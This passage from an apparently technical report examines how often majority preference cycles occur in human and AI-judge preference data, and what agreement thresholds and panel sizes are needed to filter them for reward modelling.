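Few datasets have enough annotators for such a test. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts, and the only video dataset that Omar and colleagues used has 74 to 90 per pair. With 25 judgments, a response needs 21 votes to show two-thirds support. Jiang and colleagues found that annotators often split on these pairs, so many pairs would fall short. The 5% error rate also applies to each pair separately, so if all 500 pairs had exactly two-thirds support, about 23 would still pass by chance.

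*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports a more optimistic figure for a related problem, measuring how polarised annotators are. Accuracy improved little beyond 20 annotators per item. But 20 is still a small number for testing an agreement threshold. At two-thirds support, the standard error with 20 annotators is 10.5 percentage points, more than the gap between the thresholds for three responses (66.7%) and four (75%).

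Broukhim and colleagues found that human raters agreed more with one another when an AI model gave the two responses very different ratings. Among the fifth of text prompts with the widest gap, a single rater matched the panel's winner 78% of the time, compared with 49% for the fifth with the narrowest gap. For a limited budget, they propose using two raters for pairs with a wide gap and three for the rest. Two or three raters are too few to test a threshold, but a developer could use the gap in the model's ratings to decide which pairs to send to 40 raters.

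### Cycles in the sample and cycles in the population

A cycle in a dataset may reflect the views of the population or only those of the people sampled. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, argue that researchers have worried too much about whether a sample contains a cycle and too little about whether its majorities match the population's. They treated national election surveys from the United States, Germany and France as separate populations and drew 10,000 random samples of each size.

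In the 1996 American survey, majorities preferred Clinton to Dole and Dole to Perot. Only 29% of five-person samples reproduced this order. Another 68% gave a different transitive order, and 3% gave an intransitive result. A developer who checked such panels only for cycles would therefore miss most of the wrong results. Samples of 50 gave the right order 80% of the time, and samples of 101 did so 92% of the time.

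The number of people needed depends mainly on the margin between the two most closely matched options. In the German survey of 1976, two parties were only two percentage points apart, and even samples of 2,000 voters failed to reproduce the majority order 19% of the time. Among French Communists in 1988, who largely agreed with one another, samples of three were right 77% of the time.

An agreement threshold screens out such near ties in a large sample, but not in a small panel. In the German survey, no majority between two parties exceeded 64%, so a two-thirds threshold should have removed every pair. But three randomly drawn voters will be unanimous at least 25% of the time on any pair, even if the population is evenly split.

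Samples can hide cycles as well as create them. If three equal factions hold the three rotated rankings, a panel of three shows the population's cycle only when it contains one member of each faction, which happens 22% of the time. In every other panel, at least two members share a ranking, so the majority verdicts match that ranking. Finding no cycles in small panels is therefore weak evidence that the population has none.

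### Asking the same person twice

So far, each annotator's answer has been treated as fixed, but people often change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared chatbot responses to their own past queries and repeated 75 of these comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

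This is a small study. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 78%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Some of the remaining 32% may also have been answers of "about the same" rather than reversals. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a proposal in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) to check annotators' effort by showing them the same pair twice. The proposal assumes that a fully committed annotator will be highly consistent over time. If conscientious people often change their answers on close pairs, such a check would penalise them too.

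A simple model illustrates what instability does to a threshold. Suppose each annotator leans towards one response and answers accordingly 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two answers then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, the rate in the study. If a share s of the population leans towards A, expected measured support is

0.2 + 0.6s.

Even if everyone leans towards A, measured support in a large group is only about 80%. Measured support reaches two-thirds when 78% of the population lean towards A, and it reaches 75% when 92% do. It can reach the 89% threshold for nine responses only by chance.

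In this model, instability increases the amount of data needed but does not create strong cycles. Random errors pull the support for every step towards 50%, so the highest level of support that all three steps of a cycle can reach in a large group falls from 66.7% to 60%. The developer could therefore lower the threshold, but only by relying on an estimate of how often annotators err.

Real inconsistency may not be random in this way. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people in the PRISM dataset who had scored identical or nearly identical exchanges with a chatbot more than once. In 136 of 683 cases, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 points. Each score is for a single response, so a change of 15 points does not necessarily reverse a preference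 between two responses.

Ghafouri and colleagues' second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. The less consistent half of the annotators rated the prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, though Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce a better reward model. A larger panel drawn from the same pool would reduce random error but not a shared tendency, such as the lower ratings from the less consistent half.

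## How often do cycles occur in real preference data?

In the best available data on AI outputs, panels of five designers each compared four AI-generated images per prompt, and majority cycles occurred on about 12% of prompts. Random rankings would produce cycles on 21% of prompts. There appears to be no published rate for human annotators comparing text responses. Majority cycles hardly ever occur in national elections, where surveys cover more than a thousand people.

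### Why text datasets do not answer the question

Text datasets usually don't have three responses per prompt or don't have several annotators who compared all of them, so they cannot show majority cycles. MT-Bench, a widely used set of 80 two-part questions, comes close because people compared answers from six chatbots. It contains 3,355 human judgments on 1,814 pairs of answers (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*). But more than one person judged only 961 of those pairs, so there are few triples of answers that several people compared.

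*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) describes SummEval, a set of news summaries, as 100 documents with summaries from 16 systems, each scored by three annotators. The study averages the three scores, and averages cannot form a cycle. If the same three people scored every summary of a document, a researcher could check their separate scores for majority cycles.

Other papers on text responses take their evidence of cycles from other sources. Liu and colleagues prove that cycles become almost certain in long lists, but they cite only a study of Danish elections to show that cycles occur in real data. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) is a large collection of human preferences between long answers to questions, but it gives cycle rates for AI judges.

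### Four images and five designers

*TASTE* reports how often cycles occurred in human judgments, though the judgments were of images. Two panels of five professional designers judged posters, flyers, logos and similar work by four image generators. One panel judged style and the other judged how well the images followed the prompt. For each prompt, every designer on the panel compared the four images in pairs, without knowing which generator had made each one. There were nine criteria, each with its own 80 prompts, for a total of 720 prompts.

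None of the 3,600 sets of comparisons made by individual designers contained a cycle. This is surprising, since people often change their minds about close pairs, but the procedure may have prevented contradictions because the designers kept choosing "until their ranking was settled". The majority cycles in these data therefore come from combining consistent rankings.

| Panel | Criterion | Prompts with a cycle, out of 80 | Share |
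|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Overall preference | 12 | 15.0% |
| Style | Mood and tone | 10 | 12.5% |
| Style | Visual hierarchy | 7 | 8.8% |
| Style | Colour harmony | 11 | 13.8% |
| Style | Typography | 6 | 7.5% |
| Following the prompt | Overall preference | 12 | 15.0% |
| Following the prompt | Colour accuracy | 9 | 11.3% |
| Following the prompt | Spatial accuracy | 12 | 15.0% |
| Following the prompt | Typography | 5 | 6.3% |

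Of the 720 prompts, 84 (11.7%) have a cycle, compared with about 152 expected from random rankings. On four criteria (visual hierarchy, colour accuracy and both kinds of typography), the rate is significantly below the random one even with only 80 prompts per criterion. The differences between the criteria could easily be chance (a chi-squared test on the nine counts gives a p-value of about 0.5), so there is little reason to think that typography really produces fewer cycles than overall preference.

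For comparison, *TASTE* also reports cycle rates for three older datasets, cut down to the same size, five people and four items. In the first, about 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. The second contains ratings of popular films. In the third, HPSv2, ten annotators ranked AI-generated images by quality, and *TASTE* used only the four best image generators.

| What people judged | Panels of five with a cycle among four items |
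|---|---|
| Image quality | 6.0% |
| Sushi | 10.7% |
| Graphic design (average of nine criteria) | 11.7% |
| Films | 14.6% |
| Random rankings | 21.1% |

The film figure may be less reliable than the others because people rated films from one to five, so turning the ratings into strict rankings of four films means breaking many ties. The other rates are similar, which suggests that five-person panels judging four text responses might also have cycles on roughly 5% to 15% of prompts, but that is an extrapolation from rankings of pictures and food.

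All of these cycles depend on narrow votes. Five consistent annotators can give the three steps of a cycle at most ten votes in total, and each step needs at least three, so at least two of the steps must have passed by three votes to two. Requiring four votes out of five would remove every cycle in these datasets, because four items cannot form a cycle under that rule. It would also drop the 47% of *TASTE*'s pairs that split three to two.

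A three-to-two vote is also weak evidence of what designers in general prefer. If three out of five designers prefer one image, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all designers who prefer it runs from about 15% to 95%. Many of the 84 cycles might disappear with a larger panel, and new ones might appear on other prompts.

One of *TASTE*'s baselines makes the designers look more united than they were. On average, 74.1% of the panel was on the majority side of a pair. The table of results compares this with 62.5% for random rankings, but 62.5% is the chance that five random votes split three to two. The average majority under random voting is

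(20 × 60% + 10 × 80% + 2 × 100%) / 32 = 68.75%,

because 20 of the 32 possible sets of votes split three to two, ten split four to one and two are unanimous. The designers' agreement was thus about five percentage points above chance, not nearly twelve. The significance tests in *TASTE* use the correct distribution, so they still show that the agreement is real.

### Do low cycle rates rule out factions?

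*TASTE* infers from its low cycle rates that the designers share a weak common ranking and are not divided into factions. It argues that factions would produce more cycles than random rankings do, but only certain kinds of factions would.

Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, point out that a majority cycle among three options requires voters with all three rotations of a ranking (ABC, BCA and CAB). Two camps that each share a single ranking have only two rankings, so they can't produce a cycle, however strongly they disagree. On a panel with an odd number of members, the larger camp wins every pair on which the camps disagree, so the majority follows its ranking.

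Two camps with opposite rankings can even reproduce the other averages in *TASTE*. Suppose 70% of designers rank the images A, B, C, D and the other 30% rank them D, C, B, A. On average, 74.6% of a panel of five would be on the majority side, compared with 74.1% in the real data. *TASTE* also measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two people give the same ranking, −1 if their rankings are opposite and about 0 if the rankings are random. Its average is 0.16 for the two camps and 0.15 for the real designers. Camps this rigid would probably show up in how agreement varies from prompt to prompt, but the cycle rate is not enough to distinguish them from a shared ranking with some random error.

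Three camps with rotated rankings would be easier to detect. If the camps were equally large, a panel of five would have a cycle whenever no camp had a majority on it, which would happen 37% of the time. A low average rate shows that such divisions are not the norm, but they could still occur on some prompts. If designers split into three such camps on just under a third of prompts and agreed completely on the rest, the overall rate would be the observed 11.7%.

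A more direct test is whether the same designers consistently agree with one another. On the style panel, the same designer was in the pair that disagreed most on each of the five criteria. The other panel had a similar outlier on three of its four criteria. *TASTE* treats these two designers as individual raters with low agreement. That may be right, but a minority taste shared by a fifth of all designers would look the same on a panel of five. A larger panel would be needed to distinguish the two explanations.

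The choice of threshold depends partly on how annotators disagree. Three equal camps with rotated rankings can produce a cycle with up to two-thirds support for each preference, while two camps cannot produce one at any threshold. If annotators mostly split into two camps, such as people who want short answers and people who want long ones, cycles are a minor problem even when agreement is low.

### Elections

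Elections provide far more data. Barbaro and Kurella studied 253 elections using surveys in which people rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. The surveys averaged about 1,700 respondents per election. Each person's ratings imply a consistent ranking, with ties where two ratings are equal.

Every election had a Condorcet winner except Peru's 2011 presidential election, where the cycle disappeared after weighting. Four other elections had a cycle below the winner. Counting Peru, five of the 8,099 possible groups of three parties or candidates formed a cycle, or 0.06%. *TASTE* gives the number of prompts with a cycle instead of the number of cyclic triples. Four images can contain at most two cyclic triples, so between 2.9% and 5.8% of its triples must be cyclic, at least 47 times the rate in elections.

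The result is also robust to sampling error. Barbaro and Kurella resampled each survey's respondents 10,000 times. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, no resample had a cycle that left the election without a winner. The main exceptions were Peru again, where 18% of resamples had such a cycle before weighting, and Iceland in 2003, where 11% did.

Narrow majorities alone did not produce a cycle. In the 2017 Dutch survey, the liberal party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 people to 327, and the VVD beat the Green party by 376 to 368. D66 also beat the Greens, so reversing both of the first two results would create a cycle. But the only strict ranking that helps to reverse both is Greens, VVD, D66, which just 50 of the 938 respondents held. Most other changes that would reverse one result leave the other alone or strengthen it.

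Barbaro and Kurella also cite a 2025 study of 196 parliamentary elections by Desai and Kalandrakis, which found that most had no party that strictly beat every other. But every election had at least one party that no other party beat. The two studies disagree about how often there is a clear winner, but neither finds that cycles regularly leave every party beaten. Barbaro and Kurella list only two national elections from the earlier literature that probably had a cycle, the Danish election of 1994 and the American one of 2016.

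Low-dimensional opinions cannot fully explain why cycles were so rare. Three dimensions were enough to describe people's ratings in 49% of the elections, and two were enough in another 34%. Half-space preferences guarantee no cycles only above 66.7% support in two dimensions and 75% in three, yet simple majorities almost never formed a cycle. The spread of opinions must also have been far from the worst case. One sign of this is that people rarely ranked the most centrist of three parties last.

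Feld and Grofman point out that even a slight shared preference can prevent cycles in a large electorate, because random rankings almost completely cancel out. For example, suppose 10% of people rank three options in the order A, B, C and everyone else ranks them at random. Then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with about 55% of the vote, so a very large electorate has almost no chance of a cycle.

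The same leaning barely changes the cycle rate for a panel of five, which a direct calculation puts at 6.8%, compared with 6.9% if all the rankings are random. Election results are therefore a poor guide to how often a handful of annotators will produce cycles. They are better evidence about the population those annotators represent. However, voters know the parties well and have fairly stable views about them, which may not be true of annotators who see four new responses.

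### AI judges can contradict themselves

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators. These models usually compare two responses at a time, so a cycle in their judgments may come from one model's inconsistency rather than from conflicting views.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked two OpenAI models to compare the outputs of three chatbots on each prompt in a standard test set. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive on 4.0% of prompts when the three chatbots differed widely in quality, and on 8.5% when they were similar. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive on 21% to 23% of prompts, whatever the difference in quality, which is close to the 25% rate of cycles expected if a coin flip decided each of the three comparisons.

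The researchers also measured how strongly a judge contradicts itself, which the simple percentage doesn't measure. They used the Bradley–Terry formula to predict each of three preferences from the other two, then calculated how far the prediction was from the judge's actual preference. The result is 0 when the three preferences fit the formula exactly. It ranged from 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and from 0.26 to 0.27 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

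Much of the inconsistency came from position bias, a tendency to prefer a response because it comes first or second. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, reversing the order changed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of prompts. Averaging over both orders instead of picking one at random reduced GPT-4-Turbo's intransitivity by 17% to 44%. Position bias doesn't explain all of the intransitivity, because GPT-4-Turbo still produced some intransitive verdicts on prompts where the order made no difference.

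How researchers combine a judge's results from the two orders can matter more than which judge they use. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested two models on MT-Bench, either combining the judge's answers from the two orders or averaging its probabilities for each answer across the orders before picking one.

| Judge | Intransitive triples when combining answers | Intransitive triples when averaging probabilities |
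|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2–2.6% | 0.3–0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8–23.4% | 2.3–4.0% |

The upper end of each range comes from judges that explained their reasoning before answering. Reasoning made the verdicts less transitive, although it often made Llama's verdicts more accurate. Xu and colleagues also found more intransitivity with reasoning.

Part of the difference between the two columns comes from ties. If a judge's answer changes when the two responses are swapped, combining its two answers gives a tie. Wang, Zhang and Choi count a triple as intransitive if A beats B and B ties with C but A does not beat C. Such a triple need not contain a cycle, so an agreement filter may have no cycle to remove. *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts triples where A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C are not tied. *LFQA-HP-1M* counts only complete cycles, and reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2%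 for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These different definitions make rates hard to compare across studies. The *LFQA-HP-1M* figures also show that newer judges are not always more consistent.

The number of responses makes comparisons harder still. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* had AI judges compare summaries by eight systems for each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle. Eight summaries form 56 triples, which gives many chances for a cycle, and one odd verdict can create several. For example, a judge that ranks all eight consistently but prefers the worst to the best creates six cyclic triples, one with each summary in between. On the worst document, 30% of one judge's triples were cyclic, more than the 25% expected from coin flips.

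### Five questions can act like five voters

Data from AI judges can also contain cycles even when no judge contradicts itself. In *Close and Sort*, Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) used scores that ten AI judges had given to 63 systems on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions for chatbots. They sorted the systems into nine groups of seven with similar ability and divided 200 questions into 40 blocks of five. Each combination of judge, group and block is a profile, and 1,249 of the 3,600 profiles (34.7%) contained a cycle of three systems.

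The judge gave each answer a score, so its preferences could not form a cycle on any single question. The cycles come from adding up results across five questions. One system may be better at mathematics, another at coding and a third at writing, so that each beats the next on most questions. Each question corresponds to an annotator with a consistent ranking of the seven systems.

The 34.7% rate can't be compared directly with the 11.7% in *TASTE*, because seven systems form 35 triples and four images form only four. The 34.7% implies only that at least 1% of triples were cyclic. If the five questions had ranked the systems at random, 6.9% of triples would have been cyclic, or 2.4 per profile on average. The researchers also deliberately chose systems of similar ability, which makes close results and therefore cycles more likely.

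Many of these cycles may disappear with more questions. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over their whole test set, they found no cycles among 20 chatbots, which form 1,140 triples. Cycles appeared only rarely when they asked GPT-4-Turbo once per comparison, with the answers in random order.

Liu, Chen and Yan also asked how much of each profile a two-dimensional model could describe. The model gives every system i two numbers, x_i and y_i, and sets the log-odds that i beats j to

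x_i y_j − y_i x_j.

This formula can represent both cycles and ordinary rankings. If every y is 1, it becomes x_i − x_j, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Even a single scale of quality uses both numbers, so two dimensions here do not mean two separate features of quality.

The model captured 89.2% of the variation in the log-odds, measured by their squares, and 84.2% in the profiles with a cycle. But only 103 of the 1,249 cyclic profiles still had a cycle in the model's version. The model can fit most of the variation and still miss nearly all the cycles because close results add little to the squares. A system that wins on all five questions gets log-odds of 2.40, while one that wins three to two gets 0.34, so the unanimous result counts about 50 times as much after squaring. Without ties, at least two steps of every three-system cycle are three-to-two results, as with five designers. The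 89.2% is therefore good evidence that the strong preferences have a simple structure, but weak evidence about what causes the cycles.

### Are the contradictions just noise?

Researchers disagree about whether an AI judge's cycles are random errors. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) assumes that most are, and uses them to find and filter out unreliable verdicts. It accepts that some cycles could be genuine, for instance when one response is more accurate and another more creative. *Who can we trust?* (2026) supports treating cycles as a sign of unreliability. In its tests on SummEval, AI judges its model rated as less reliable had more cycles, with a correlation of 0.90 between estimated reliability and freedom from cycles.

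*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reaches a different conclusion for language models' own preferences, including their choices in moral dilemmas. It tests whether a single ranking with random noise could explain the inconsistencies, and rejects that explanation for every combination of model and dataset. The test also covers inconsistencies that aren't cycles. If a model prefers A to B and B to C, its preference for A over C should be at least as strong as the stronger of those two preferences. A model can break this rule without preferring C to A.

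When a developer asks one AI judge the same question many times and treats the answers as a panel, repetition averages out random errors, so an agreement threshold can remove the cycles they cause. Systematic contradictions remain because every answer comes from the same judge. If the judge reliably prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, all three preferences can have 100% agreement, and no threshold will remove the cycle without discarding every preference. Using several different judges helps only if they do not share these contradictions.

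## Do annotators' judgments satisfy the assumptions about dimensions and spread of opinion?

Annotators' average preferences depend largely on a few features, but there is no reliable estimate of how many dimensions annotators differ on. The evidence fits a single broad cluster of opinion better than several distant ones, although disputes over refusals and ambiguous prompts may be exceptions.

The number of dimensions matters less for short lists, because the threshold for four responses never exceeds 75%.

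### Features behind the average choice

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a text's internal representation into features that people can interpret. A small number of features accounted for most of the predictable preference signal across seven datasets. In an earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which covered six datasets, much of the signal came from five to ten concepts, such as an answer in several paragraphs with headers.

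In the theorems, d counts only the dimensions on which annotators differ, so these counts are not estimates of d. If half the annotators liked long answers and half disliked them equally strongly, length would cancel out in the average but would still count toward d.

The same problem affects a method based on principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied it to 550,000 pairs of responses, some labelled by people and some by AI. For each pair, they subtracted a reward model's internal representation of the rejected response from that of the preferred one. Analysing these differences gave 2,048 or 4,096 components, depending on the model. The first component alone scored 73.5% on a standard benchmark, against 73.3% for an ordinary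 reward model trained on the same data.

Luo and colleagues then used five examples of an attribute, such as humour or scientific rigour, to set the weights of the top 100 components. With the smaller model, this raised average accuracy from 71.4% to 90.0%, and using more than 100 components helped little. But 100 random directions reached 84.8%, so much of the improvement came from having many directions to adjust. The attributes were also benchmark categories, and the method does not use information about who made each choice. The figure of 100 is therefore weak evidence of how many dimensions separate real annotators.

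### Features that distinguish individuals

Estimating d requires data that record who made each judgment. PRISM records this for 1,500 people from 75 countries, who wrote their own prompts and scored up to four responses to each.

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) fitted the kind of model that the theorems describe. They learned B reward functions that everyone shares and gave each person a weight for each function. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so B functions correspond to B − 1 dimensions. The researchers compared the model's accuracy on held-out comparisons with that of PAL, an earlier model in which each person has an ideal point, and that of a single reward function for everyone.

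| Model | PRISM, people in the training data | PRISM, new people | Summaries of Reddit posts, all annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 64.0% | 61.0% | 63.7% |
| Ideal points (PAL) | 70.8% | 59.0% | 64.1% |
| Personal weights (LoRe) | 71.0% | 71.0% | 66.5% |

The gain on PRISM is large, considering that the model had fewer than four examples per person. On the Reddit data, which had only 40 annotators but many more examples from each, the gain was under three percentage points. Bose and colleagues chose B by cross-validation, trying values from 2 to 50 and keeping the one that best predicted held-out data. Without further assumptions about spread, B = 2 would require a threshold of 50% and B = 50 would require 98%.

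A follow-up study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found smaller individual differences. Two years later, it asked 530 of the PRISM participants to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. One chatbot had learned from everyone's pooled preferences, and another had also learned about each participant. Participants chose the personalised chatbot's first response as the best of the four in 31.8% of trials and the pooled one's in 28.5%. After longer conversations, they rated the personalised chatbot only 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale.

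Changing tastes probably don't explain the small difference, because 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they had written down two years earlier still applied. Kirk and colleagues suggest that pooled training already captures some individual preferences, since different people ask about different things. This makes PRISM imperfect evidence about cycles, which depend on how people differ over responses to the same prompt.

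### Why the best-fitting number is usually too low

Adding a dimension improves cross-validated predictions only if there are enough comparisons to estimate each person's weight on it. With fewer than four comparisons per person, including a real but minor dimension can make predictions worse. The number of dimensions that predicts best is therefore normally a lower bound on d.

Dimensions on which annotators disagree can also stay hidden when the responses they compare are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* examined 21 language models on two dimensions from research on global values, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. When a model generated four responses independently, on average only 15% of the sets included one that favoured traditional values. Asking the model to write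 four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. If all four responses are secular, the choices among them can't reveal that annotators disagree about tradition.

The estimate can also be too high. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, created artificial annotators who each liked or disliked 13 features of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. Their model learned features from 60,829 comparisons and then predicted the choices of 500 new annotators. Its accuracy held up across populations with different levels of disagreement only when it could learn 32 or more features. The model probably needed extra features because the ones it learned matched the true ones imperfectly.

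Other numbers are design choices. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes preferences between AI responses with 15 dimensions that a language model proposed.

### What accurate predictions leave open

Accurate predictions do not show that annotators have half-space preferences. With m responses and m − 1 dimensions, a half-space model can fit any set of consistent rankings, so the assumption restricts rankings only when the number of dimensions, d, is small. Even with a small d, a model with 71% accuracy gets 29% of comparisons wrong. If 29% of annotators had unrestricted views, the threshold for ruling out cycles in two dimensions would rise from 66.7% to 76.3%.

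That reading is pessimistic, because many of the errors are probably noise. In *PRISM-X*, participants rated and ranked the same four conversations, and the two methods gave the same favourite only 68.8% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues found that some PRISM participants gave conflicting scores to the same response, and no model could predict both scores.

Accuracy also barely distinguishes between models with different structures. An ordinary reward model rules out cycles. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) extended one with a component that can represent them. With one base model, this improved the benchmark result by only 1.23%, a difference that would be easy to miss.

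A better test would collect many people's rankings of the same responses and count the rankings that a d-dimensional model cannot produce. PRISM cannot be used for this because it has only one annotator per prompt. Community Alignment cannot be used either, because the order of each person's three rejected responses is unknown, as *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out.

### One centre or several camps?

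*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* also reports the best evidence for a single centre, a survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each, which the researchers had selected to bring out differences. Two responses reflected opposite values, one was balanced and one was a language model's default answer. The distribution of participants' average positions on the two value dimensions had a single peak near "balanced", although many people in every country were clearly in each of the four quadrants.

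A distribution with a single peak need not be log-concave. Suppose opinion forms three narrow ridges that meet at the centre, like the spokes of a wheel. The density is highest where they meet, but almost everyone on two of the three spokes can support each step of a cycle. Each step then has nearly two-thirds support, so the cycle passes a 64% filter.

Averaging can also hide camps. Each participant's position on a dimension is an average of about seven choices at most, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the opposite values and 0.5 is balanced. With so few choices, the distribution of positions would have a single peak even if participants formed two equal camps with true averages of 0.4 and 0.6.

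Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, provides some evidence against a large camp with opposite tastes. For each of 1,394 PRISM participants, Raj fitted the formula

score = slope × shared reward + offset,

where the shared reward comes from a model trained on everyone's preferences. A high offset means that a person scores everything generously, and a steep slope means that they use more of the scale. Neither changes the order of the responses. A negative slope would reverse it, but only one participant had one.

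This result is weaker than it looks, because Raj's method pulls each person's slope towards the average, especially when there are few ratings. The method would also miss three groups with rotated rankings if they all agreed on which responses were clearly good or bad. Even with a separate slope and offset for each person, the typical prediction error was 23 points out of 100, which could reflect other differences between people as well as noise.

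Demographic groups do not appear to form separate camps in this respect. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English explained the slopes and offsets. Only the effect of gender on offsets remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of their variation.

*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) does report clusters, though among people labelling texts as sexist or not. A clustering algorithm divided 348 annotators of English texts into groups of 75, 224 and 49, who labelled 22%, 44% and 64% of texts as sexist. Such an algorithm always finds groups, even where there are no gaps between people. The clusters' silhouette score, which is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters, was 0.43. People spread evenly along a line and cut into three equal groups would score about 0.59.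 The comparison is rough because the study used several features, but the clusters could be slices of a continuous range from lenient to strict. If preferences followed a range like that, simple majority rule would produce no cycles.

The low cycle rates in *TASTE* also count against three equal camps with rotated rankings, but not against two camps.

### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines why annotators disagree in MultiPref, which has four annotators for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five for each of 12,000. Annotators preferred opposite responses on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. The last column of the table is an inference from their descriptions, because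 pairs alone cannot show whether opinion forms a continuous range or separate camps.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Likely pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% | continuous range |
| Format | 20% | 32% | continuous range |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | continuous range |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | unclear |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% | camps that change with the prompt |
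| Safety | 16% | 0% | possible camps |
| Whether to refuse | 5% | 4% | possible camps |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% | unclear |
| What the AI is able to do | 4% | 4% | unclear |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | noise around one view |

Errors are the clearest case of noise. Two annotators may both want a correct answer, but only one notices a mistake. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) lists annotators' mistakes as a source of unreliable labels, alongside subjective prompts and differing criteria, such as tone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement has causes other than error, and that more than 75% is influenced by factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt.

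Length is the most common cause of disagreement among annotators. On its own, it is also the least likely to produce cycles, because simple majority voting produces none when annotators have a range of ideal lengths or split into two camps. PRISM told its chatbots to keep responses under 50 words, so it is a poor dataset for measuring disagreement over length.

Cycles become possible when several causes of disagreement combine. The percentages in each dataset add up to about 160%, so the average disagreement has about 1.6 causes. Only the ways in which responses to the same prompt differ can contribute to a cycle, so the number of relevant dimensions may be well below the ten causes in the table. That number can still exceed 1.6, because annotators may disagree about length on one pair of responses and about format on another.

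Ambiguous prompts are more likely to split annotators into camps. One prompt in HelpSteer2 asks the AI to pretend to be a database server. In one response, the AI introduces itself as a server, while in the other it displays a command prompt and waits for input. Annotators who expect one of these may see little value in the other, and there is little room for opinions in between. Since the camps depend on how people read each prompt, clustering annotators across a whole dataset would probably miss them.

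Annotators' judgments about refusals may or may not fit a single dimension. They fit if responses range from full help through a cautious partial answer to a flat refusal, and everyone prefers the responses closest to their own position. But some people may find a partial answer with a lecture worse than either full help or a flat refusal. Each of the three responses can then be somebody's last choice, and a single dimension no longer describes the disagreement.

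### What each pattern requires

If a prompt's responses differ in two respects, a threshold of 67% rules out cycles for any spread of opinion. If annotators differ in ten dimensions, the threshold must be 91% for lists of at least 11 responses. If the spread of opinion is log-concave, 64% is enough in both cases. The survey of values makes roughly such a spread plausible, but some annotators will probably not fit it. If a fifth of them had arbitrary views, the threshold would rise to 70.6%.

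The spread of opinion can matter far more than the number of dimensions. In one version of Barreto and colleagues' experiment, each artificial annotator was equally likely to like or dislike each of the 13 features. Opinion was therefore symmetric about its centre, so a simple majority would be enough to rule out cycles in a large population. Without that symmetry, 13 dimensions could require 93% agreement.

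If annotators fall into separate camps, higher thresholds are needed again, but how high depends on the number of camps. If everyone in a camp has the same ranking, the largest of k camps contains at least 1/k of the annotators, so a threshold of (k−1)/k is enough. That is 67% for a prompt with three distinct readings and 75% for one with four. A threshold of 91% could be necessary only with 11 or more camps.

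## What does filtering by agreement throw away?

An agreement filter can discard far more data than removing the cycles requires. In *TASTE*, requiring four of the five designers to agree would remove every cycle but drop 47% of the pairs, when dropping 2% would have been enough. Filtering also leaves some responses with no link to the others and discards the questions that divide people most. The remaining labels contain fewer errors, though. Experiments suggest that a moderate filter rarely lowers test scores, but most of these tests would not detect the loss of a minority's views.

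### How many pairs survive

Many datasets come with the average size of the majority but not the share of pairs that would pass a given threshold. For a panel of five whose members must choose a side, the average sets limits on that share. Every majority is at least 60%. A four-to-one vote adds 20 points to that and a unanimous vote adds 40. If M is the average majority and K is the share of pairs with at least four votes on one side, then

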